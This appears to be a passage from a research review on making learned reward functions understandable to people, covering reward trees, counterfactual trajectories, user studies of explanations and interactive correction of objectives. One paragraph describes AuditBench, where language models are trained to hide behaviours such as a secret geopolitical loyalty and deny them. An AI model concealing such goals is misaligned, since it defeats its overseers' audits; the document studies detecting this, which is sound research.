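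The simplified reward is also equivalent to the original only in theory. Potentials don't change which behaviour is best, but they can make it easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may not do what a reader would expect from the simplified plot.

### Comparing a run with an altered one

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows people two runs that start from the same moment, with the reward for each. In its illustration, a car that drives straight ahead scores +4, and an altered run in which it swerves towards the next lane scores +2. The viewer can guess that the reward penalises swerving, or perhaps getting close to the other lane, but can't tell which from this pair alone because the altered run does both.

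A computer can generate endless pairs like this, so the hard part is choosing good ones. Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria. The two rewards should differ a lot, while the runs themselves should be similar and short. The pair should branch at a moment when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others, and the altered run should be plausible for the agent. The pair should also add something that earlier pairs didn't cover. A search procedure adapted from game-playing programs found the best pairs but took about 15 seconds for each.

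In the test, Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a person. The network learned from 800 pairs of runs by a simulated rescuer in a burning building, with the runs described by 46 hand-picked measurements, such as average distance from an object. It then predicted the rewards for new runs. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at best, where 1 would be perfect, so the pairs carried information about the objective but left a good deal out.

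It is hard to say how well a person would do. Nobody is likely to look through 800 pairs, and a person can follow only a few of the 46 measurements that a network can compare at once. Keeping the runs short made little difference to the network, but Wehner and colleagues point out that it could still matter to people.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites controlled studies in which "what if" explanations of an agent's actions improved people's understanding of its behaviour. It also reports that such methods have so far been applied only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

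### Building objectives that people can read

Another option is to avoid the opaque network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers several ways to do this, including representing the reward as a finite-state machine, a chart of the stages of a task and the rules for moving between them. Reward trees are among the better-tested designs.

A reward tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. Each series of answers ends at a "leaf", which holds a fixed reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, grow one from comparisons between pairs of runs:

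1. Give each run a total score, so that runs which usually win their comparisons score higher.
2. Give each leaf a reward by averaging the scores of the runs that pass through it, counting a run for more if it spends longer there.
3. Add the question that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and repeat.
4. Remove questions that turn out not to help.

One experiment compared rewards learned by trees and by neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. A program that had access to the true reward made 1,000 comparisons for each task. The table shows how much performance the agents lost by training on a learned reward instead of the true one. A loss of 100% would mean flying no better than at random.

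| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase an aircraft that turns at random | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5% |

A negative number means the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. All figures are medians over ten attempts. The trees reduced performance on every task, though only slightly on two of them. For both kinds of learner, results dropped sharply only when more than about 20% of the comparisons were answered wrongly.

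In return, people get an objective they can inspect. Bewley and colleagues examined their best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. The tree had correctly learned to give a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since none of its questions used a distance below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward to being far from the target. They traced this to a single moment in one otherwise excellent flight. It would be very hard to trace a neural network's reward in this way.

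They could spot the missing distance rule because they had the true reward to compare. A pilot reading the tree would have to notice that a rule was missing, which is harder than noticing that one is wrong. Missing rules are easier to notice in a small tree. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained a tree with just three questions for a game in which a cart must balance a pole without running off its track. The tree rewarded keeping the pole upright but had no clear rule about staying on the track. In the training runs, the pole had nearly always fallen before the cart reached the end of the track, so the comparisons gave little information about running off it. Agents trained on this reward still did about as well from the usual starting position as those trained on a neural network's reward, so someone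 who only watched them play would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Kalra and Brown's trees can also learn directly from images, but each question is then a small neural network. People have to work out what the question is by looking at pictures sorted by how strongly they lead to one answer or the other.

While the tree is learning, each situation goes partly down every branch, and its reward is a weighted average over all the leaves. This smooth version often trains agents better, but the version people can follow sends each situation to a single leaf. If an agent trains on the average and its owner reads the single-leaf version, the owner is reading a slightly different objective from the one the agent pursues. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a more general form of this trade-off, in which simpler rewards are easier to read but may lack the detailed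 feedback an agent needs to learn efficiently. It suggests splitting a task into readable subgoals as one way around this.

Language models have since made it possible to learn rewards as ordinary computer code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model examples of expert behaviour and prompts it to write Python programs that score situations from those examples above others. The system keeps the best programs, shows the model where they fail and prompts it to improve them. It then trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's runs to the examples that should score below the expert's, which exposes loopholes in the program. Unlike the code-writing methods described earlier, GRACE needs neither a description of the task nor a true reward to check against.

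On three of four simulated walking and hopping tasks, the better of GRACE's two versions scored higher than both neural-network methods. On the fourth, a humanoid, it scored 5,921, against 6,521 for the better neural-network method. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to a language model. These results suggest that a readable reward no longer has to produce a worse agent, at least in simulations like these. But the reward is written as code, which most owners of a household robot can't read unless something translates it for them.

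Programmers could also be misled by how exact the code looks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward program can do what it was written to do and still be misaligned if the variables available to it leave out something important. The coffee robot would have this problem however clear its code was, because it has no measure of the cup's distance from people.

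## Do people understand a learned objective when it is explained, and at what effort?

The owner of the coffee robot could read "uprightness 0.95, laptop distance 0.05" and still wrongly predict its route. Researchers therefore test people after showing them an explanation, and many also ask how hard it was to follow.

### Two ways to measure understanding

Sanneman's thesis proposed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the real one. When she tried them on people, they fell into two groups, one capturing whether the person has the right features and weights and the other whether the person would choose the right behaviour.

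Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure from each group. For feature ranking, people put the features in order of importance. The researchers split this order into pairs, such as "uprightness counts more than speed", and compare them with the pairs in the real reward:

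feature ranking = pairs that appear in both lists / different pairs that appear in either list

Suppose the coffee robot also has a feature for speed, and its real order is uprightness, laptop distance, speed. Its owner thinks the order is uprightness, speed, laptop distance. The two lists share two ordered pairs, because both put uprightness above each of the other features. They order laptop distance and speed differently, so there are four different pairs in all and the owner scores 2/4 = 0.5.

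For best demonstration, people give the behaviour that they think the reward would score highest:

best demonstration = 1 − (best score − score of the person's choice) / (best score − worst score)

All the scores come from the reward being explained. With the robot's learned weights, route A scores 0.865, route B scores 0.795, and a third route, C, scores 0.515. An owner who thinks the robot would take route B gets 1 − 0.07/0.35 = 0.8, because B scores 0.07 less than the best route and the gap between the best and worst routes is 0.35.

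That owner may rank the features perfectly, but knowing that uprightness counts more than the laptop doesn't tell them that the laptop's weight is below one sixth, which decides between A and B. The 0.8 is also generous, because routes A and B are close together on the robot's scale even though the owner has good reason to care which one the robot takes.

The measures can also disagree because feature ranking compares only the sizes of the weights, so an owner who wrongly thought the robot was trying to get close to the laptop would lose no points. Best demonstration would probably reveal this mistake, but someone who knows nothing about the robot has a one in three chance of picking the best of three routes by guessing.

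Researchers who explain other kinds of AI system often use a prediction test called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with distinguishing two versions of it. In forward simulation, a person sees a situation and an explanation and predicts what the system will do. In counterfactual simulation, they see what the system did, and why, and predict what it would do if something changed. The second version suits learned objectives well because someone who has watched the robot take route A can repeat "route A", but has to understand the trade-off to predict what the robot would do if the laptop moved.

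Researchers can also test people's understanding without naming any features. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agreement score that later helped practitioners tune the moon lander. The score compares a person's ranking of example behaviours with the reward's ranking. It was designed to check the reward, but it could also test whether a person understands the reward, if they are asked to rank the examples as the robot would. This might be the most practical test for a neural network's reward, which has no list of features to rank.

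### Explaining an agent in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together. They built a game in which an agent controls a tank on a map divided into four quarters. The agent makes 14 decisions, each time choosing one object to attack. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging its own side.

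One explanation was a set of saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's predictions. The program finds these objects by altering one at a time, such as by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the predicted reward changes. The other was a set of reward bars, which break down the agent's predicted future reward for each possible target into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

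None of the 124 participants had taken an AI course or was studying computer science. Some saw the maps, some the bars, some both and some neither. At each decision, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked the descriptions against four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

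People who saw both the bars and the maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over none, but the bars seem to have contributed more. Anderson and colleagues found that everyone who saw the bars, with or without maps, scored higher as a group than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086).

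The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own side, so it learned to expect heavy losses from such damage even when it was about to attack an enemy and would never choose to hit a friend. Eight participants described this mistaken expectation, and all eight had seen the bars. This is an advantage for the bars, but about half of the participants saw them, and roughly seven in eight of that half did not mention the flaw.

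Participants rated their workload using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, success and frustration. Those who saw the bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both reported more time pressure than would be expected from the separate effects of the bars and the maps combined (p = 0.015).

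Better descriptions did not always bring better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups, and people who saw neither were the most accurate. At one of these, someone who saw no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone who saw both guessed wrong after trying to account for the agent's own health, who was friend or enemy, and which enemies had more health.

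The bars helped at other decisions. The agent attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack, but many people expected it to rescue a friendly city from a tank. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, the groups with bars predicted better than the groups without. At one of the hardest of the three, 19 people predicted correctly, and about 13 of them had seen the bars.

The time limit may explain part of the overload. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, and those with both explanations had up to four rows of maps to study as well as the bars. The owner of a household robot could take longer or ignore one of the explanations. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people call up explanations when they want them, because at four of the decisions at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. More worryingly, no group's predictions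 showed any sign of improving over the session, even after a dozen explanations.

### Complete explanations and broader ones

The reward bars show one decision at a time. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many different ways to explain the reward itself, for rewards with few features and with many.

When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and their workload was higher. Telling people the features and weights directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, which counts against the earlier expectation that showing behaviour would work better for complex ones. But full or nearly full information also came with a higher workload.

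Among the less direct explanations, those using broader concepts helped people understand the objective best. In the most complex settings, they also came with less workload, and people rated them more favourably.

The designer's choice therefore depends on what else the person is doing. Someone with ten minutes to check a new robot might as well see all the weights, but probably can't use them while cooking as the robot works. In her thesis, Sanneman reports experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots shared the work. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots, and she suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated plans.

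Broader concepts work only if somebody picks suitable ones, and Sanneman found that the right choice depends on the task, the situation and the user. If the coffee robot had learned a high weight for books and almost none for the laptop, a concept such as "care with belongings" would hide the mistake.

### Letting a program choose the groups

Sanneman and colleagues looked for a way to pick the groups automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method that squeezes a detailed description through a narrow channel and tries to keep whatever helps to predict one chosen quantity. Here the quantity is the reward. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

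I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

X is the full set of features, Y is the reward, and Z is the group that a person sees in place of X. I(Y; Z) measures how much the group reveals about the reward, and I(X; Z), called complexity, measures how much detail about the features it retains. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The number β, which is unrelated to the β that described a person's reliability, sets the penalty for complexity. Raising it produces fewer, coarser groups.

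Suppose a robot's learned reward for entering a room is 1.0 for the hall, 0.8 for the kitchen, −0.8 for the study and −1.0 for the bedroom. An explanation could show each room's reward separately, or group some rooms and show each group's average.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each room separately | 2 bits | 0 |
| Hall and kitchen; study and bedroom | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Hall and study; kitchen and bedroom | 1 bit | 0.81 |
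| All four rooms together | 0 bits | 0.82 |

Distortion is the average squared error of predicting each room's reward from its group. The two groupings in the middle are equally complex, but one shows 0.9 and −0.9, which is nearly right for every room, while the other shows 0.1 and −0.1, which is almost as useless as a single group.

These two groupings also give the same number of bits of information about the reward, since each narrows four possible values to two. But bits don't measure how far apart the values are, so Sanneman and colleagues judged explanations by distortion.

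They predicted that people would understand less as distortion rose, and that workload would rise with complexity. To test this, they showed people grids of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, the best square was worth 1 and the reward fell steadily with distance from it. In the random grid, neighbouring squares had unrelated rewards. The explanation was a coloured map that divided the grid into one to eight groups.

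The researchers also had to vary distortion without changing complexity, so they made some maps that grouped squares by row or column. These groupings had little to do with the squares' rewards, like the grouping of the hall with the study.

Each of the 51 participants saw one map for each grid. They ranked the squares by importance, marked the best path from start to goal, and answered the NASA workload questions. The researchers removed six people who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete, then found these correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities always rise and fall together, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. The last two columns come from a second experiment on colours.

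| | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Colours, smooth reward | Colours, uneven reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 | not significant | not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

In the grids, less distorted maps clearly led to better answers on both measures. The very strong correlations for feature ranking are less surprising given that the map stayed in view during the questions, so people could read the order of the squares from it. The correlations were weaker for finding a path, which took an extra step of planning.

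The correlations also don't measure how well people did. In a model fitted to the answers from both grids, a map with no distortion corresponded to an almost perfect path but a feature ranking score of only about 0.35. Feature ranking is a harsh scale, because a pair in the wrong order both lowers the numerator and raises the denominator. Even so, a designer who looked at only one of these scores could misjudge how much people had understood.

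### When the explanation is in the wrong place

The colour experiment had 47 participants, and the researchers excluded two. A robot crossed a grid collecting coloured samples, and the reward for each sample depended on how much blue it contained. In one version the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue, and in the other it jumped up and down between eight bands. The explanation was again a map of groups, this time covering a separate chart of 122 colours.

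People who saw less distorted maps again ranked the colours better, but they did not find significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck, even with uninformative maps. The others had to look up each sample on the colour chart and carry its value back to the grid, whereas in the first experiment the values were already on the grid. An owner who reads a laptop weight on a phone screen and then has to imagine the robot's route faces much the same difficulty.

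The colour task also took more effort. In the fitted models, a map with a single group had a workload of about 80 points in the grid task and 156 in the colour task. Each extra bit of complexity went with about 34 more points in the grid task and 39 in the colour task. By these estimates, an uninformative colour map took more effort than a grid map with four equal groups. The tasks and participants differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the display alone, but cutting detail from an explanation may matter less than putting it where people need it.

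### Should designers use the method?

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, look up the corresponding complexity, and then choose the grouping with the least distortion. The last step has good support from the grids. The evidence linking complexity to workload is weaker, since the link was significant in only one of the four separate tests. It became significant in both experiments when the researchers pooled the answers and adjusted for some people reporting more workload than others. This suggests that the effect is real but too small, compared with the differences between people, to predict how hard one person will find one explanation. The samples were also small. In the published version of the study, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) say they aimed for at least three answers for each of 15 combinations of grouping and complexity.

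The method has a more serious weakness as a way to find mistakes in an objective, and clips of important moments share it. It measures distortion against the learned reward, so it leaves out whatever the robot undervalues, such as the laptop. If the laptop and uprightness features vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, hiding the laptop adds about 0.0002 to the distortion, while hiding uprightness adds 0.075. A short explanation would therefore describe the robot's objective very accurately but omit the one weight that its owner needs to correct. A designer could avoid this by always showing any feature the owner has mentioned, whatever its weight.

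The exact method also slows down as the number of situations grows. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate versions to help, but a grid of 25 squares gives little indication of what the groups would look like for a robot in a house.

### Explanations can also save effort

Sanneman and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which explanations raised people's workload, some in which explanations lowered it by providing critical information, and some in which explanations made little difference.

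One possible reason is that the studies compare explanations with different alternatives. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* compared the bars with another explanation and left out the people who had none. But working out why a robot failed without an explanation also takes a lot of effort, and an explanation could replace some of that work.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) is closer to the case of a robot that tells its owner what it thinks they want. It tested an agent that shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals. Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.235), so any workload the information added was too small for the study to detect. People felt the collaboration was better, although they performed no better.

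Some of the effort is also worthwhile. Anderson and colleagues consider the effort of understanding a problem and learning from an explanation valuable, or at least necessary, unlike the effort of searching for the relevant part of the screen. The NASA questionnaire doesn't separate the two. A person who reports high mental demand after studying the reward bars may have been thinking hard about the agent's trade-offs or may have been confused. Reporting workload alongside a test of what people learned, as Anderson and Sanneman both did, would help.

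### People's ratings are a poor substitute for a test

Asking people whether an explanation was clear is easier than testing them on it. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did both with 286 people. Participants read a short story about an imaginary person, saw a virtual agent's suggested answer to a question about it, and then chose their own. The agent was right about 70% of the time. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation for its suggestions, and an eighth saw none.

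Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, with a maximum total of 210. Explanations of what would have to change for the agent to give a different answer scored highest, averaging 177. A table of the probability of each answer scored lowest, at 145, significantly below every other type of explanation. The group with no explanations averaged 158.

Presentation seems to matter even for this kind of number. Another group saw a sentence giving the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer, and rated it at 166. A robot that reported only "80% sure" would give its owner the type of explanation that people in this study liked least.

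However, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took or how often they followed the agent's advice. People who gave higher ratings got slightly more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.15. Ratings correlated much more strongly with trust in the agent (0.56). A designer who chose an explanation by its ratings could therefore increase people's trust in the agent without improving their understanding of it.

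The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the results show how people understand each format at its best. The results also concern single answers rather than objectives. No participant had to predict what the agent would favour in a new situation, which is what the coffee robot's owner needs to know.

### From grids to language models

The rewards in Sanneman's experiments were simple enough to print in full. The agent in the strategy game used neural networks, but its designers had split its reward into six named types before training it. A chatbot's reward model is too complex to print in full, and its reward isn't split into named types beforehand.

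Recent research on language models mostly explains individual answers, and it often uses another model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate network on each type of explanation and measures how much better it predicts the original model than a network trained without explanations. This makes it easy to compare many explanations, and the paper justifies the method with earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of usefulness. But the ratings that Silva and colleagues collected only weakly predicted how well people did, so agreement with human judgements is not strong evidence that people would learn the same things as the network.

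*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that language models standing in for people "can bypass explanations". A language model might predict another model's answer from the question alone, because the two learned from similar text. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation, as several of these studies do, removes some of this advantage. But the comparison doesn't show whether a person would notice the same clues in the explanation as the language model, or have the patience to look for them.

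Fluent prose is not enough to make an explanation useful, even when the reader is a model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), one language model predicted how another would answer a changed version of a question. Some of the explanations it received listed the words that had most influenced the original answer. When a language model rewrote these lists as fluent text, the explanations improved the predictions only very slightly.

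*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase prediction task to test whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps human users and language models predict its behaviour. The same design would work for a reward model. People would guess which of two answers it scores higher, read an explanation of its objective, and then guess again on new pairs.

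## Do explanations help people find and fix a wrong objective?

The owner of the coffee robot has to notice that a weight of 0.05 is too low for the laptop, and then get the robot to change it. An explanation may help with one of these tasks and not the other.

Some experiments on finding faults concern objectives. Others concern classifiers, which sort things into categories, such as photos by breed of dog.

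### Guessing an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could work out an agent's objective from an explanation of its decisions. They trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

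In each question, participants saw one moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked one of the four goals. All 100 participants tried four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A clip of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A chart and description of the rewards it expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9% |
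| A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% |
| A map of the parts of the screen that most affected its next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |

Only the clips beat guessing on all four goals. Even with a clip, people often misread the agent that was trying to die. They chose the right goal 45% of the time, and 49% of the time they thought it was trying to survive or to eat pills and ghosts. The reward chart did slightly better on this agent, at 50.5%, because no other agent expected negative rewards. A chart like this might therefore expose a sign error of the kind Carey described, although it was little better than guessing on the other three goals.

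Participants also couldn't tell when they were wrong. When shown the sentence naming the next action, they felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and how easy they found an explanation to use. Silva and colleagues similarly found only a weak link between ratings and correct answers.

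Some participants said the survey confused them, and each question showed a single moment of play. An owner who watched for longer might do better. But they would also have to think of the goal themselves, which is harder than picking it from a list of four.

Comparing an objective with examples of what somebody wants seems to work better. In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water game, mostly based on ones people wrote in Booth and colleagues' experiment. The practitioners also had an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, and had to pick the reward function that suited the expert better. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw how well each reward function agreed with the ranking, they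 were right 93% of the time, and their average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

The score requires somebody to rank the examples first, and the study didn't count that time. The score also shows that a reward is wrong, but not why. Adding a chart of where the two rankings differed raised success only to 95%, but most participants liked this version best. One said it showed what behaviour the reward favoured.

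### Looking for a false clue

A classifier can learn to rely on a clue that works in its training data but has no real connection to the task, much like the network that predicted reward in *Seaquest* from the score display. Researchers can plant such a clue and check whether people find it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs, the breeds the classifier predicted, and heat maps of the parts of each photo that most influenced the classifier. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

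The heat maps showed that one classifier relied on the backgrounds of the photos, and most testers said the maps had not highlighted the part they expected. Yet the median rating was 2 with two of the three types of heat map and 3 with the other, and some testers recommended the classifier. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. People who don't know dog breeds might have paid more attention to the maps. The result suggests that the coffee robot's owner may find a low weight for the laptop on a screen less convincing than a near miss with the laptop.

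These testers could at least see the false clue in the heat maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer checking a system that diagnoses arthritis from X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told one group about possible false clues. The table shows the median recommendation for a faulty dog classifier, again on a scale of 1 to 5.

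| Explanation | People not told about false clues | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The training examples that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| A test of how much chosen concepts matter | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more doubtful, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. The only group to reject the flawed classifier had both a warning and the concept test. Someone has to name a concept, such as "hospital tag", before running this test, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't find a clue that nobody has thought of. The same group gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3, just one point away from its rating of the flawed one.

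Adebayo and colleagues also measured the explanations without human judges. Heat maps often highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it, so an engineer could raise a false alarm. Even someone who knew about a blurred background would find it hard to detect with the heat maps or the concept test. When the test images didn't contain the tag, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. Similarly, the coffee robot's owner would learn little about the laptop from explanations of trips through rooms without one.

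*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown clues, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, a good score would not show whether a person could use the explanation.

### Getting a program to suggest suspects

If people can confirm a suspicion but struggle to form one, a program could supply the suspicions. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels and prompts it to list recurring surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. The language model also writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so later stages can check for it exactly.

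*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) takes a similar approach to sound. The system cuts out the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, captions them and uses a language model to find recurring concepts. A person can then read a short list of concepts instead of listening to hundreds of clips.

These lists can contain many false leads. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 32 models trained on data from real patients. A language model that saw only the predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that did not hold up when the researchers checked them against the model. A hospital using this method would need to check the reported problems in the same way.

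The closest work to objectives concerns language models. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts, while tools that look inside the model helped only in some cases. The agent's success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained in.

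No people did the investigating, so the results don't show whether a person could use the same tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow extra training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviours that arise naturally.

### Knowing the fault is only half the job

EluciDebug, an early system for sorting email, gave people explanations they could act on, showing how much each category's overall likelihood and the contents of a message had contributed to the result. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of such systems, reports that the explanations helped people understand the classifier and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

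Robots can be harder to correct because people usually do it by pushing the arm, and an owner who knows exactly what is wrong may find that no push expresses it. Ngui and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants the cup kept away from the laptop when both are on the table. Moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them, so the owner has to move one of the objects.

Other preferences depend on the state of an object, such as avoiding the laptop only when the cup is open. Ngui and colleagues taught this with two sets of examples. In one, the robot carried an open cup away from the laptop. In the other, it carried a closed cup, and the researchers marked every part of the movement as equally acceptable. Two of their models learned almost perfectly to ignore the laptop when the cup was closed. An older method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the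 same rule for open and closed cups. The researchers made all the examples themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would know which kind of correction to use.

A robot can make the choice easier by naming the feature it is unsure about, as Merker and colleagues' robot does. A robot can also make proposals, explain them and learn from the person's answers.

### Three scouts and a commander

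*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this last approach with a computer game. One person commands three robot scouts, which must cross an unknown map of 400 squares. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander sees how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100, but can't tell the scouts. The scouts begin by giving every goal 25%.

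In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of what the commander wants and move. They have to learn this because they can't keep proposing routes until the commander is satisfied.

The scouts interpret each answer with the same choice formula as other reward learners. The commander chooses between a plan that includes the proposal and one that doesn't, and the scouts value both plans using their current estimate. After each answer, the scouts compare what the chosen plan would achieve with what they expected on average, and move their estimate in the direction of the difference, so an answer they already expected changes little.

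Here is one update with invented numbers. The proposed route would save time but miss some resources.

| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with the proposal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Progress without it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Estimate before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate if the commander accepts | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
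| Estimate if the commander rejects | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, both options are worth 0.5, so the scouts give each answer a 50% probability. They learn nothing about devices or exploration from the answer, because the proposal doesn't affect those goals.

The scouts then take a second step, which assumes the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts calculate how each would have changed their estimate. They assume the commander tends to choose the combination that brings the estimate closest to the true values, so they shift the estimate further in the direction that distinguishes the actual answers from the alternatives. In the example, this could raise the weight on time from 0.35 to about 0.45. Lazarski and Fisac's block-building robot relies on a similar assumption, but here the researchers tried it with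 people.

The scouts always propose the routes they currently think best. They could learn more from proposals whose answers were harder to predict, but Yuan and colleagues worried that such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the routes they think best also shows the commander what the scouts value, so if all three ignore the suspicious devices, the commander can see that they are underrating that goal.

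### What explanations changed in the game

Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each proposal, such as the route being among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw the brief reason and a fuller explanation, which added what the scout would give up and how the scouts' estimate of the goals was changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups.

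The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four goals make six pairs. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
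|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' final estimate and the true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent number of pairs in the right order, out of six | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

A random ranking would get three pairs right. Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn significantly more, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

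This is good evidence that explanations can help people correct an objective, though the final estimates were far from perfect. The brief reason may have worked because it described the route rather than the scouts' objective. A commander who cares mainly about time can answer correctly after learning that a route is fast, without knowing what the scouts believe.

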